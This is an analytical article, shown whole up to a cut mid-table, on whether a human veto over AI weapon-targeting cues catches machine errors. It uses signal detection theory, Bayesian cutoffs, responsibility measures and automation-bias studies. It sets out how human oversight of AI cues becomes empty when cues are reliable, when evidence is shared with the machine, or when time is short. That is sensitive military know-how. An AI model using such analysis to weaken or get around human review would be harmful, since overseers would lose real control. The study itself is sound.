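# How the reliability of AI cues shapes whether a human veto over weapons catches errors

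## What does a person with a veto over a weapon decide?

Armed forces increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to look for targets. Software sorts through drone video, satellite images, radar returns and telephone records, and marks the objects and people that resemble military targets. Some systems also recommend when to strike and with which weapon. Every regional command of the US military already uses one such platform, the Maven Smart System, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In most of these systems, a person can still veto an attack. Officials respond to worries about machine error by pointing to this veto. In 2026, for example, a US defence official said that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own (Amoussou, *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, 2026).

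Whether the refusal catches the machine's errors is a separate question, and discussing it requires three terms. A *target cue* is a machine's signal that an object or person is or may be a target. A *fire cue* is a machine's recommendation to engage (attack) a target now or to hold fire. A *veto* is a person's refusal to let a cued engagement go ahead.

### From sensor to shot

American forces that combine several services divide an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess (Modern War Institute, *Targeting at Machine Speed*). Sensor operators find something of interest, fix its position and follow it as it moves. Staff then decide whether and how to attack it, a crew fires, and somebody checks the result. The US Army uses its own cycle, D3A, which stands for decide, detect, deliver and assess.

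Real targeting is less orderly than either list suggests. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, a review from the University of Southern Denmark (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), describes several layers of people and machines that pass information to one another. It cites an estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of targeting. Most of the work on a target is therefore done before the person with authority to fire looks at it.

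The review sorts military decision aids into those that describe data, those that predict and those that prescribe. A target cue can come from description, as when software draws a box around a truck in drone video, or from prediction, as when software scores the likelihood that a man belongs to an armed group. A fire cue is a prescription, such as a recommendation to hit this truck now with this missile. Every recommendation to shoot depends on a judgement that the object is a target, so a mistake in the target cue carries over into the fire cue. The fire cue can also be wrong when the target cue is right. For example, the truck may be a real missile launcher that has just stopped beside a school bus. An operator who refuses that shot is not disputing the target cue, so a fair count of the operator's errors has to treat the two cues separately.

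*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional walk-through by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, illustrates where a human veto comes in the targeting process. Software flags twelve sites with unusual activity, including a disused community centre. A phone enters the area and sends a text, and the machine translation contains the words "launching soon". The system matches the phone to a man called Christo and gives him a risk score of seven out of ten, just high enough to class him as an enemy fighter. An analyst has three minutes to confirm or reject the score, and confirms it after skipping part of the evidence. Airwars wrote the story as a warning, so it is not evidence of how often such things happen. The analyst can veto the score, but the score depends on an anomaly alert, a machine translation and an identity match, and nobody can recheck all three in three minutes. The commanders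 who act next receive a report that already includes the analyst's confirmation.

### Consent and override

Some weapons fire only if a person consents. Others fire unless a person overrides them, so they fire if the person does nothing.

If an operator looks away for ten seconds to answer a radio call, a weapon under consent does not fire. At worst, a target escapes, though people may die if that target was an incoming missile. Under override, the weapon fires, and if the cue was wrong it may hit a friendly aircraft. A broken data link or an undecided operator has the same effect as the distraction. An investigator also knows that a human acted before each shot under consent, but under override cannot tell from the shot alone whether the operator agreed, hesitated or was asleep.

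Writers on autonomous weapons usually call a human "in the loop" if the weapon needs their consent to engage, and "on the loop" if they can override it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a definition of on-the-loop weapons as robots that choose targets and apply force while a human operator watches and can override them. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), uses different terms. A *semi-autonomous* weapon should engage only targets that an operator has selected. An *operator-supervised autonomous* weapon can select and engage targets on its own, but is designed to let operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that the two pairs of terms match only roughly.

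Both official definitions leave the person with limited control. In a semi-autonomous weapon, the machine may find, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, rank the selected ones and time the shot. The operator chooses the target, but that choice may cover a whole group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, so one approval can release fire on many objects. If one vehicle in a column of ten is an ambulance, the operator has to notice it before giving the approval that covers them all. The operator of a supervised weapon can end an engagement, but how useful that power is depends on the time between the cue and the damage.

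The same hardware can often run with either a human veto or a requirement for human consent. Just Security gives the example of a drone that its maker has marketed with an operator on the loop, though the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each engagement. Consent in that case is a procedure that a commander could reverse. American policy would not automatically prevent this. Horowitz (2025) observed in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the human-in-the-loop requirement officials and commentators often cite does not exist.

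The US military has begun to move in that direction for steps that come before the decision to use force. Citing documents seen by Bloomberg, Amoussou wrote that a human initiates each action under existing US targeting procedure, while a revised doctrine from April 2026 foresees AI starting some steps under human supervision. Officials say that people will still make every decision to use force. But when software starts a step that a person can halt, that person is exercising an override, and someone later uses the step's output to decide whether to consent. In 2026 the White House also ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

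### One AI, two battlefields

Psychologists and engineers describe imperfect detectors with *signal detection theory*, which sorts every judgement into one of four outcomes. When software looks for missile launchers among ordinary lorries, a cue on a launcher is a *hit* and a launcher without a cue is a *miss*. A cue on an ordinary lorry is a *false alarm*, and an ordinary lorry without a cue is a *correct rejection*.

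These outcomes depend on two properties of the detector, which may be a human or a machine. *Sensitivity*, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is how well the detector can tell targets from non-targets, regardless of how readily it reports a target. The *criterion* is how much evidence it needs before reporting one. A sharper camera raises sensitivity by making launchers easier to tell from lorries. A commander lowers the criterion by telling the crew to report anything with a long tube on its back, and the crew will then report more launchers but also more lorries carrying drainpipes.

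In the standard model, where the evidence for targets and for non-targets follows two bell curves of equal width, the formula is

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. An AI that marks 90% of targets and 10% of non-targets has a d' of 1.28 − (−1.28), or about 2.56. Lower its criterion and it might mark 97% of targets and 25% of non-targets. Raise it and the figures might be 75% and 3%. The sensitivity is the same at all three settings. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, noted that the system's designer typically fixes the setting, so somebody other than the operator has usually decided which kind of error the operator will meet.

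The cues the operator sees also depend on the *base rate*, the share of examined objects that really are targets. An AI with the same 90% and 10% rates might examine 1,000 objects in each of two settings. The first is a town with a few hidden launchers, where 50 of the objects are targets, and the second is a massed armoured advance, where 500 are.

| | 50 targets in 1,000 | 500 targets in 1,000 |
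|---|---|---|
| Hits | 45 | 450 |
| Misses | 5 | 50 |
| False alarms | 95 | 50 |
| Correct rejections | 855 | 450 |
| Total cues | 140 | 500 |
| Share of cues that are right (PPV) | 32% | 90% |
| Share of uncued objects that are not targets (NPV) | 99.4% | 90% |

The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of cues that are right, which is 45 out of 140 in the town and 450 out of 500 in the armoured advance. The *negative predictive value* (NPV) is the share of uncued objects that are not targets. A patrol that drives past an uncued lorry in the town is relying on the NPV, which is high there.

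The AI classifies 90% of the objects correctly in both places, but that figure is of little use to an operator deciding whether to trust a cue. In the town, two cues out of three are wrong, and an operator who approved them all would attack 45 targets and 95 things that are not targets. In the armoured advance, nine cues out of ten are right, so the operator is looking for an occasional mistake. At three minutes a cue, the time the analyst has in the Airwars story, reviewing every cue would take seven hours in the town and twenty-five in the armoured advance. The next section calculates how much evidence a person should demand at each PPV.

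People respond differently to a machine's cues than to its silence, and researchers measure the two responses separately. *Compliance* is following a cue, as when a gunner fires at the marked vehicle. *Reliance* is taking no action or precaution when the machine is silent, as when a gunner rests or watches another screen because no alarm has sounded.

A person can comply with an alarm with or without checking the evidence. Schuler and Yang's *Adapting to Imperfect Automation* calls it *blind* compliance when a person follows the alarm without checking, and *verified* compliance when the person checks first. In the study, 41 university students did a tracking task in a simulated surveillance drone mission while an aid with pre-set errors announced "danger" or "safe" about four photographs on another screen. A human figure in any photograph counted as a threat, and about 30% of trials contained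 one. The aid was right in 70% of its "danger" announcements and 84% of its "safe" ones. Students had to leave the tracking task to check the photographs. They followed 29% of alarms without looking in the first 25 trials and 54% in the last 25. By then, 31 of the 41 had settled at an extreme. About half of those 31 blindly followed more than 90% of alarms, and the rest blindly followed fewer than 10%. A weapon's log might show the same approval whether or not the person checked, though only a person who checked could have caught an error.

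### Errors that a veto cannot reach

A person with a veto decides only whether to attack the targets the AI cues, so the veto cannot correct the AI's misses. In the town, an operator with perfect judgement would refuse all 95 false alarms and approve all 45 hits. There would be no wrong attacks, but five launchers would remain because the AI never cued them. In the armoured advance, the same operator would leave 50 enemy vehicles untouched for the same reason.

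People can catch what a machine misses when they can see the situation for themselves and act on what they see. Dixon and colleagues tested this with paid undergraduates who had to keep a drifting ball centred on a screen while also watching a gauge. A computer voice was supposed to announce when the gauge left its safe range, but it was programmed to make errors. In one group, it missed 32 of the 40 failures, and the students still reported about 95% of those misses. They could read the gauge themselves, and they had a button that worked without any alert. An operator who sees only what the AI has marked, and who can only approve or refuse, has no independent view of the situation and no way to act on a target the AI missed.

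Because of this limit, the designer's choice of criterion also affects how many errors go unreviewed. With 50 targets among the 1,000 objects, the strict setting (75% hits, 3% false alarms) produces about 28 false alarms instead of 95, and more than half of its cues are right. But it misses 12 or 13 targets instead of five. The lenient setting (97% hits, 25% false alarms) misses only one or two but produces roughly 240 false alarms. A stricter AI looks better to the person who reviews its cues, partly because no one reviews the additional targets it misses.

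Fire cues similarly omit alternatives to the strike they recommend. Suppose a system recommends bombing a weapons workshop at three in the afternoon, when people are at work inside. The operator can refuse, which prevents the afternoon strike but doesn't bring up the options of striking at night, using a smaller bomb, or watching for another day. A commander with time and staff can ask for those alternatives, but is then planning an attack, which takes more information and authority than vetoing one.

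### Two rates, and why one will not do

Among the errors that a veto can reach, the obvious measure of success is the *catch rate*, the share of wrong cues that the person vetoes. Taken alone it is worthless. An operator who refuses everything has a catch rate of 100% and has turned the weapon into scrap. The second measure is the *wrongful veto rate*, the share of right cues that the person vetoes:

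catch rate = wrong cues vetoed ÷ all wrong cues

wrongful veto rate = right cues vetoed ÷ all right cues

A person who refuses every cue stops all the wrong ones but also all the right ones. Someone who approves every cue stops none, and someone who tosses a coin refuses about half of each kind. None of the three can tell a right cue from a wrong one. A veto adds something only when the catch rate, the share of wrong cues refused, is higher than the share of right cues refused, and it adds more as that gap widens. The Department of Defense also rejects refusing everything. In its directive, it asks for a low probability of unintended engagements but specifies that this does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

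In the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues, another group of students had an aid that announced all 40 real failures and also gave 32 false alarms. They agreed with 93% of the correct alerts and 35% of the false alarms, so their wrongful veto rate was 7% and their catch rate was 65%. The students could clearly tell correct alerts from false alarms, but they still accepted about 11 of the 32 false alarms. They did so under favorable conditions, with the evidence in front of them and at least 18 seconds to judge it, and the experimenters had told them which kind of error to expect. The group had about eight students and the task involved no weapon, so the figures illustrate the measures but should not be used to predict how soldiers would perform.

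Neither rate depends directly on how many of the cues are wrong, which makes them fairer to the operator than a raw count. In the town, an operator who catches 80% of wrong cues and wrongly refuses 20% of right ones would issue 85 vetoes, 76 of them correct, and let through 19 wrong attacks and 36 right ones. In the armoured advance, the same operator would issue 130 vetoes, only 40 of them correct, and let through 10 wrong attacks and 360 right ones. A superior who counted mistaken refusals would praise the operator for having only 9 in the town and reprimand the operator for having 90 in the armoured advance, although the operator's skill was the same in both. Whether real people keep the same two rates when the cues get better is an empirical question, and it is central to much of the research on automation.

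Critics of military AI often fear that the person will become what Nadibaidze and colleagues call a "rubber stamp". The technical term is *automation bias*, which means following a machine further than its accuracy or the available evidence warrants. Its opposite, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Both definitions depend on how much reliance is warranted, so a low catch rate does not by itself show bias. In the armoured advance, an operator who has only the cues to go on and approves all 500 catches none of the 50 errors, but may have no better policy. An operator would show automation bias by approving a cue even though the video clearly shows a red cross on the marked vehicle's roof, and algorithm aversion by refusing the next twenty cues unexamined after seeing one false alarm.

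The person also needs evidence that is independent of the model. Fecteau, a US Army information operations officer, warned in the essay *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* that operators may increasingly validate a model's logic instead of challenging it independently. An analyst who checks a risk score by rereading the mistranslated text message that produced it can reason correctly and still repeat the machine's mistake. To catch the mistake, the analyst would need something the model did not have, such as a translator who speaks the dialect.

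## When would a perfectly rational person refuse a cue?

An operator examining a cued object has the machine's cue and whatever the operator can see independently. When the two conflict, the operator has to decide how strong the contrary evidence must be to outweigh the cue. A perfectly rational operator would consider how often the cues are right, how well people can tell targets from non-targets on the available evidence, and whether wrongly accepting a cue is worse than wrongly refusing one. No real operator does this calculation for each cue, but without it as a benchmark, a superior can't tell whether an operator who catches few errors is careless or is judging the cues sensibly.

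### The best criterion after a cue

Suppose the operator can reduce everything visible in the video to one number, x, for how much the object resembles a missile launcher. Ordinary lorries score 0 on average and launchers score d'. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With a d' of 1.5, the two curves overlap a good deal, so some lorries look more like launchers than some launchers do.

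Before looking, the operator knows only the PPV. If nine cues in ten are right, the odds that this object is a target are 9 to 1, or PPV ÷ (1 − PPV). Looking changes those odds. By Bayes' rule, the operator multiplies them by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more often a launcher than a lorry would produce the score x. For these two curves the ratio is

likelihood ratio = e^(d'x − d'²/2)

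The operator should fire when the expected cost of firing is lower than the expected cost of refusing:

P(not a target) × cost of a wrongful shot < P(target) × cost of a wrongful veto

Rearranged, this means that the likelihood ratio has to exceed a threshold, B:

B = ((1 − PPV) ÷ PPV) × (cost of a wrongful shot ÷ cost of a wrongful veto)

Taking logarithms turns the threshold into a score. The operator should fire only if x is above

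x* = ln(B)/d' + d'/2

The second term, d'/2, is the halfway point between an average lorry and an average launcher, where the evidence favours neither. The first term moves the cutoff away from that point unless B is 1, when ln(B) is zero. Unreliable cues or serious harm from wrongful shots push B above 1, so the operator should demand more evidence before firing. If reliable cues bring B below 1, the operator should fire even on some objects that look more like lorries than launchers. Dividing by d' moves the cutoff further for a poor observer than for a good one, because the poor observer's evidence changes the odds less.

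Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, apply the same rule to an autonomous weapon. Their cutoff lacks the term d'/2 because they measure evidence from the halfway point. They define the cost of a wrongful shot as the difference in value between sparing a non-target and attacking it, and the cost of a wrongful veto as the difference in value between hitting a target and letting it go. If a missile kills a family in a lorry and is then unavailable for the real launcher, both losses count towards the cost of the wrongful shot.

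The catch rate is the share of cued lorries that score below x*, and the wrongful veto rate is the share of cued launchers that do. The table gives both rates for an operator with a d' of 1.5, along with the results for 1,000 cues.

| PPV | Cost of a wrongful shot relative to a wrongful veto | Cutoff x* | Catch rate | Wrongful veto rate | Wrongful shots per 1,000 cues | Real targets refused per 1,000 cues |
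|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 77% | 23% | 113 | 113 |
| 0.9 | 1 | −0.71 | 24% | 1% | 76 | 12 |
| 0.99 | 1 | −2.31 | 1% | under 0.01% | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.82 | 79% | 25% | 21 | 223 |
| 0.99 | 10 | −0.78 | 22% | 1% | 8 | 11 |

The second row describes the armoured advance from the previous section, if both mistakes are equally bad. Its cutoff is surprisingly low: the operator should refuse only if the vehicle looks distinctly less like a launcher than an average lorry does. Suppose the AI cues a vehicle that looks exactly like an average lorry, with a score of 0. A launcher would produce that score about a third as often as a lorry would, so the odds that the vehicle is a launcher fall from 9 to 1 to roughly 3 to 1. That is still a 75% chance, so the operator should fire.

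In the town, where just 32% of cues were right, the same operator should be far more demanding. The best cutoff there is 1.25, which catches 89% of the wrong cues but also refuses 40% of the right ones. Moving the operator and the AI from the town to the armoured advance cuts the catch rate at the best cutoff from 89% to 24%, though neither gets better or worse at recognising launchers.

The cutoff can also fall when a wrongful veto does more harm than a wrongful shot. A ship's crew that refuses to fire at an incoming missile may die, while a wrongful shot at empty sea wastes one interceptor. If a wrongful veto is ten times as harmful as a wrongful shot, the best catch rate at a PPV of 0.9 is about 1%.

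### A safer machine with an emptier veto

When the PPV rises from 0.9 to 0.99 at equal costs, wrongful shots fall from about 76 to about 10 per 1,000 cues. The veto stops 24 wrongful shots per 1,000 cues in the first system and one per 10,000 in the second, so almost all of the improvement comes from the machine. Civilians are safer under the second system even though its operator almost never refuses a cue, so an official who judged the two by their catch rates would choose the more dangerous system.

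The comparison holds only for the same number of cues, so a rising PPV does not by itself make a campaign safer. Suppose the better AI is also faster and produces 10,000 cues in the time the older one took to produce 1,000. About 100 of them will be wrong, and the operator will catch one, leaving 99 wrongful shots, compared with 76 before.

A commander could insist on a high catch rate anyway. To catch 77% of wrong cues at a PPV of 0.99, the operator would have to treat a wrongful shot as 99 times as bad as a wrongful veto. Per 1,000 cues, the operator would then prevent about eight wrongful shots and refuse 224 real targets. That may be the right policy for strikes on suspected fighters in their homes, whom the attacker can often find again elsewhere, but it would be disastrous against rockets about to launch at a city.

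The formula doesn't specify whose values to use. Douer and Meyer note that the values may be those of the operator, the system's designer or the organisation that deploys it, and that these can differ. If a commander thinks a wrongful shot is ten times as bad as a wrongful veto, but the operator considers them equally bad, then at a PPV of 0.9 the operator will catch 24% of errors instead of the 79% they would catch using the commander's values. The commander could fix this disagreement by giving clearer instructions, but more training in spotting launchers wouldn't fix it.

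The analysis so far ignores the time operators spend examining each object, which they could use for other work. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and the PPV is 0.5, perfect use of the video prevents the equivalent of one mistake for every four cues examined, compared with approving everything. At a PPV of 0.9 it prevents one for every 86, and at 0.99 one for every 28,000. If each check took three minutes, as in the Airwars story, an operator at the highest PPV would work for 1,400 hours to prevent one mistake, so a rational person with anything else to do would stop checking.

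Schuler and Yang similarly write that a rational operator in their simulated drone mission could work out a threshold and then follow every alarm or ignore every alarm. As their students checked fewer alarms, average tracking scores rose from 156 points in the first quarter of the session to 202 in the last, while threat detection scores barely changed. Practice may explain part of the gain in tracking, but checking less did little harm to the students' scores. The stakes were a bonus of a few dollars. With ten-to-one stakes, or with lives at risk, the same calculation would justify many more checks.

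### Different criteria after a cue and after silence

The rule for cues is half of a broader theory, the *contingent criterion* model, which Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, describe it as the most common account of how people use yes-or-no aids. The machine judges first. The person then examines the same object with a criterion that depends on the machine's judgement, a lenient one after a cue and a strict one after silence. The performance of the pair is

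joint hit rate = machine's hit rate × person's hit rate after a cue + machine's miss rate × person's hit rate after silence

and the joint false-alarm rate follows the same pattern.

In the armoured advance, one uncued vehicle in ten is a target. An operator who could watch every vehicle and fire without a cue should fire on an uncued vehicle only when x is above 2.21, a score that about one lorry in 75 reaches. This operator would attack 12 of the 50 targets that the AI missed and wrongly attack six of the 450 uncued lorries.

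An operator who has only a veto never gets to use the second criterion. Both of the "after silence" terms become zero, and the equations shrink to

joint hit rate = machine's hit rate × (1 − wrongful veto rate)

joint false-alarm rate = machine's false-alarm rate × (1 − catch rate)

In the armoured advance at equal costs, the veto lowers the false-alarm rate from 10% to 7.6% and the hit rate from 90% to 88.8%.

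Designers usually choose the alarm threshold that gives the best detection and false-alarm rates for the machine alone. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled a person and an automatic monitor as two noisy channels that partly share information. They showed that the best threshold for the machine alone is not the best one for the pair, and that designers could gain a great deal by adjusting it to the operator's workload. For a veto, the equations imply that the machine can cue more freely than if it fired alone, because a reviewer removes a larger share of its false alarms than of its hits, which makes false alarms matter less. That advantage lasts only as long as the operator has time to examine the extra cues.

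Bartlett and McCarley compare several simpler rules that people could follow. Under "best decides", whoever is more sensitive decides alone. The AI in these examples has a d' of 2.56 and the operator 1.5, so the operator would approve every cue. This policy is reasonable, but it ignores the operator's own evidence. In the armoured advance, it leads to 50 wrongful shots and 50 missed targets. An operator who used both criteria and could also fire on uncued vehicles would make 44 mistakes of each kind.

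In experiments, people move their criterion in the direction that is optimal under the model, but usually not far enough. Bartlett and McCarley caution that even this shift does not prove that people reason as the model describes. Anyone who tends to agree with a machine, for whatever reason, will appear to have a different criterion after a cue than after silence.

### When the person sees the image that fooled the AI

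The formula multiplies the odds from the cue by the odds from the video, which is valid only if errors in the two sources are independent. More exactly, the lorries that the AI cues must look no more like launchers to the operator than other lorries do.

That is unlikely if both examine the same picture. The AI marks a lorry loaded with drainpipes because the load looks like a launch tube from above, and it looks like one to the operator too. The AI has picked out the lorries most likely to deceive, so the d' in the formula should measure how well the operator separates *cued* launchers from *cued* lorries. An operator with a d' of 1.5 on ordinary images may have a much lower one on these.

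Suppose the operator's sensitivity (d′) drops to 0.5. At a PPV of 0.9 and equal costs, the best cutoff is −4.14. Only about two in 100,000 cued lorries fall below it, so the operator would catch practically none of these errors. An operator who knew how weak the evidence was would be right to approve every cue.

An operator might not know that the evidence has weakened, and might keep the cutoff of −0.71 that suits a d' of 1.5. The deceptive lorries now score 1.0 on average instead of 0, so the operator catches 4% of them instead of the expected 24%. Raising the penalty for a wrongful shot to ten now helps less. With the old cutoff for that penalty, the operator catches 43% of the errors instead of 79%, and still refuses 25% of the right cues. If the operator adjusts the cutoff to the weaker evidence, the catch rate rises to 68%, but the operator also refuses 48% of the right cues, so the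 veto is only slightly better than refusing cues at random.

Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, tested how shared evidence affects a person working with an alarm. Participants monitored a system for abnormal states with a simulated alarm while doing an easy or difficult tracking task. The person and the alarm received information that was independent, partly independent or dependent. The more dependent the information was, the worse the pair became at telling normal from abnormal states. The alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, especially when the information was more dependent, which Elvers and Elrif thought was probably closer to real life.

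The size of the loss follows from the mathematics of combining two observers' evidence. If two observers each have a d' of 1.5 and pool all their evidence, their joint d' is 2.12 when their errors are independent, 1.73 when the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 1.5 when the errors are identical, because the second observer then adds nothing.

In Douer and Meyer's weapon model, the human and the machine examine unrelated properties of the object, such as its appearance and its electromagnetic emissions. This is hard to achieve, but an armed force could try. If the AI works from video, the operator could check whether the vehicle has emitted the radio signals of a launch crew. Lorries carrying drainpipes would not emit these signals, so this check would distinguish them from launchers as well as it distinguishes any other lorries. Asking for the operator's own judgement before showing the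 cue would not have this effect, because the picture would mislead the operator with or without the AI.

A test on ordinary images will therefore make a veto look stronger than it is. To avoid this, examiners would have to measure the operator's d' on images the machine got wrong.

### How much of the outcome does the human determine?

A catch rate describes what happens to wrong cues. Douer and Meyer's responsibility quantification model, or ResQu, addresses a broader question, which is how much the person influences whether the weapon fires at all. It relies on *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an event that always turns out the same way has an entropy of zero. For a weapon, the formula is

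Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z)

Z is whether the weapon attacks an object, and Y is whether the machine classified it as a target. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the attack for an observer who knows neither the machine's answer nor the person's. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer learns the machine's answer. Only the person can account for this remaining uncertainty, so the ratio H(Z|Y)/H(Z) is the person's share of the total. The ratio is 0 if the machine's answer determines whether the weapon attacks, and 1 if it gives no information about the attack.

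In the armoured advance, the AI cues 500 of the 1,000 vehicles, and a rational operator who weighs both kinds of error equally approves about 482 of those cues. Attack and no attack are almost equally common, so H(Z) is very close to 1 bit. Without a cue there is never an attack, so no uncertainty remains. After a cue there is an attack 96.4% of the time, which leaves 0.22 bits. Half of the vehicles are cued, so the average remaining uncertainty, H(Z|Y), is 0.11 bits. Dividing this by H(Z) gives the human's share, 11%. If wrongful shots count ten times as much, the operator approves only 70% of cues and the share rises to 47%.

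Douer and Meyer let their operator attack uncued objects too. In their main example, the human share falls below 20% once the machine's d' is more than double the human's, if both place the same value on each outcome. They conclude that putting a person in the loop does not guarantee them a meaningful role. A person whose values differ from those built into the machine has more reason to depart from its advice, so the share rises to 40 or 50% when the human's criterion differs from the machine's by more than a factor of ten, even if the machine is three times as sensitive.

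Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model against people's choices in two laboratory experiments. In the first, 60 students in Tel Aviv used a simulated aid to sort rectangles into "intact" and "defective" items by length. When the students discriminated well (d' of 2.3) and the aid poorly (d' of 1), the model predicted a human share of 87%, and the measured share was 85%. With the abilities reversed, the model predicted 12%, but the measured share was 46% because the students gave the better aid too little weight. The model therefore describes an ideal user more accurately than a real one working with a superior aid.

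The model's assumptions also limit what it can show about weapons. It assumes that the operator is rational, knows the machine's error rates, has evidence independent of the machine's, and never learns or gets tired. It also ignores time, so it gives the same score to weapons that wait for consent and weapons that fire unless overridden. If an operator is distracted for ten seconds, the second kind fires and the first doesn't.

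A more basic limit is that the ratio measures the operator's influence but not whether that influence does any good. In the armoured advance case, an operator who tossed a coin over every cue would have a share of 62%, more than five times the rational operator's. A government that set a minimum human share for its weapons could therefore meet it by employing worse operators.

A measure based on bad outcomes avoids this problem. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, score a policy by how much it raises the probability of a bad outcome compared with a reference policy, with a minimum of zero. They then discount the score if the policy saves money or effort. If the reference is the rational operator in the armoured advance, and a bad outcome is a wrongful shot or a wrongful veto, the coin-tosser raises the probability of a mistake on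 each cue from 9% to 50% and scores 41 percentage points. The operator who approves everything raises it from 9% to 10% and scores about one. These scores depend on the choice of reference, and blanket approval would look much worse compared with an operator who had a second, independent sensor.

### Rational and biased failures to veto

Control-room workers at a dairy in Israel had good reason to obey an alert even when it was wrong. When a sensor reports that one of the dairy's 30 milk containers is empty, a worker presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a short circuit makes a sensor report a full container as empty. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, calculated that 99.975% of the alerts are right. The workers thought they could judge a container's state correctly 90% of the time without the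 sensor, by remembering when they had last filled it.

The worker's own judgment is good evidence, but the alert is far better. When a worker believes that a container is full and the sensor reports it empty, the container is still empty 99.8% of the time. Flushing a full container costs 5,040 shekels on average, and walking over to check an empty one costs 750 in lost production. When the worker doubts an alert, flushing therefore has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, compared with about 748 for checking. The best policy is to obey every alert, which gives the worker a ResQu share of zero.

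Douer and colleagues then described to five of the dairy's employees an incident in which an operator on a busy shift obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room worker thought the action was mostly right. The shift supervisor, the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker all held the operator largely or fully responsible. Five people at one dairy are too few to establish how common such judgements are. But the supervisor raised a serious objection, that the operator could have called and asked, an option the calculation leaves out. However, if a 15-minute delay costs 750 shekels, or 50 a minute, a call expected to save 11 shekels would be worthwhile only if it delayed the flushing by less than 14 seconds.

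A weapon with equally reliable cues could call for a different answer, because the consequences differ. At the dairy, a suspicious worker should hold back only if the wrong flush is at least 444 times as bad as an unnecessary check. The difference is nowhere near that large for milk, but it might be for a strike on a block of flats if the attacker could wait an hour and look again.

Whether a failure to veto was rational or biased depends on the evidence the operator had at the time. Suppose the AI in the armoured advance wrongly cues two lorries, and the operator, who gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, approves both. The first looked like an average lorry, with a score of 0, and had a 75% chance of being a target, so approving it was the right decision despite the bad result. The second had a score of −2, perhaps because its canvas was open and its cargo of furniture was visible.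 Even with the cue, it had only a 13% chance of being a target, so approving it was automation bias.

ResQu cannot separate the two, because it averages over many decisions. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), Douer and Meyer therefore added a score for how reasonable a single action was. It compares the expected value of the chosen action with that of the best one available, given what the person knew. The best action scores 1, and a much worse one scores close to 0. In their example, a system with a d' of 2.0 reports a target. Based on that report alone, the chance that a target is present is 72%. The person, with a d' of 1.5, sees something that strongly suggests there is no target, and combining the two sources lowers the chance to 8%. The person rejects the report. This refusal scores 1, even though the target turns out to be real and missing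 a target was the most heavily penalized mistake in the example.

The score depends on the units an investigator uses for costs and benefits. Douer and Meyer give a case where the second-best action scores 78%. Multiplying every cost and benefit by ten would not change the best decision, but it would lower that score to about 9%. An investigator can use the method to rank the options, but the exact percentage means little.

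Investigators will seldom know precisely what an operator saw. Over many cues, however, they can recover the operator's sensitivity and cutoff from the two rates defined in the previous section:

d' = z(catch rate) − z(wrongful veto rate)

x* = z(catch rate)

An operator who catches 24% of wrong cues and refuses 1.3% of right ones has a d' of 1.5 and a cutoff of −0.71. If a missed target and a wrongful shot are equally bad, this is perfectly rational at a PPV of 0.9. At a PPV of 0.5 it is strong evidence of automation bias, since an equally able operator should catch 77% of wrong cues. That inference depends on agreement about how bad each error is, because an operator who believed a missed target was much worse than a wrongful shot would choose the same low cutoff.

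Another operator might also catch 24% of wrong cues but refuse 15% of right ones, which gives a d' of only 0.33. At a PPV of 0.9, this operator would make 24 justified refusals and 135 mistaken ones per 1,000 cues. Telling the operator to challenge the AI more often would mostly add mistaken refusals, because the operator has little evidence that distinguishes the AI's errors from its successes.

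## How do false alarms change people's responses, compared with misses?

Real operators have to learn from experience how often the cues are wrong, whereas a rational operator knows the PPV and sets a criterion to suit it. After many false alarms, real operators may respond late or stop responding, which psychologists call the *cry-wolf effect*.

Joachim Meyer, an engineer at Tel Aviv University, proposed in 2001 and 2004 that false alarms and misses change different behaviours. False alarms lower compliance because people stop believing the cues, while misses lower reliance because people stop trusting the machine's silence and go back to watching for themselves. Dixon and colleagues thought Meyer had implied, without stating it, the strictest version of the theory, in which false alarms affect only compliance and misses affect only reliance. People would then go on trusting the machine's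 silence however many false alarms it gave.

If that is right, misses should have little direct effect on a veto, since an operator has no cue to refuse when the AI misses a target. Misses could also have an indirect effect, because an operator who doesn't trust the AI to cue every target may spend time searching uncued vehicles and have less time to check the cued ones. False alarms should lead directly to more refusals. In the town, 57% of the AI's cues are right at its strict setting and 17% at its lenient one, so operators should refuse a larger share of cues at the lenient setting. The theory does not predict which cues they will refuse.

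### Higher criterion or lower sensitivity?

Many false alarms could raise people's criterion. They could also lower people's sensitivity, perhaps because people get distracted or stop looking carefully. The table shows how each change would affect an operator who starts with a d' of 1.5 and favours neither answer, assuming half the cues are right.

| Change in the operator | Catch rate | Wrongful veto rate | Refusals per 100 cues |
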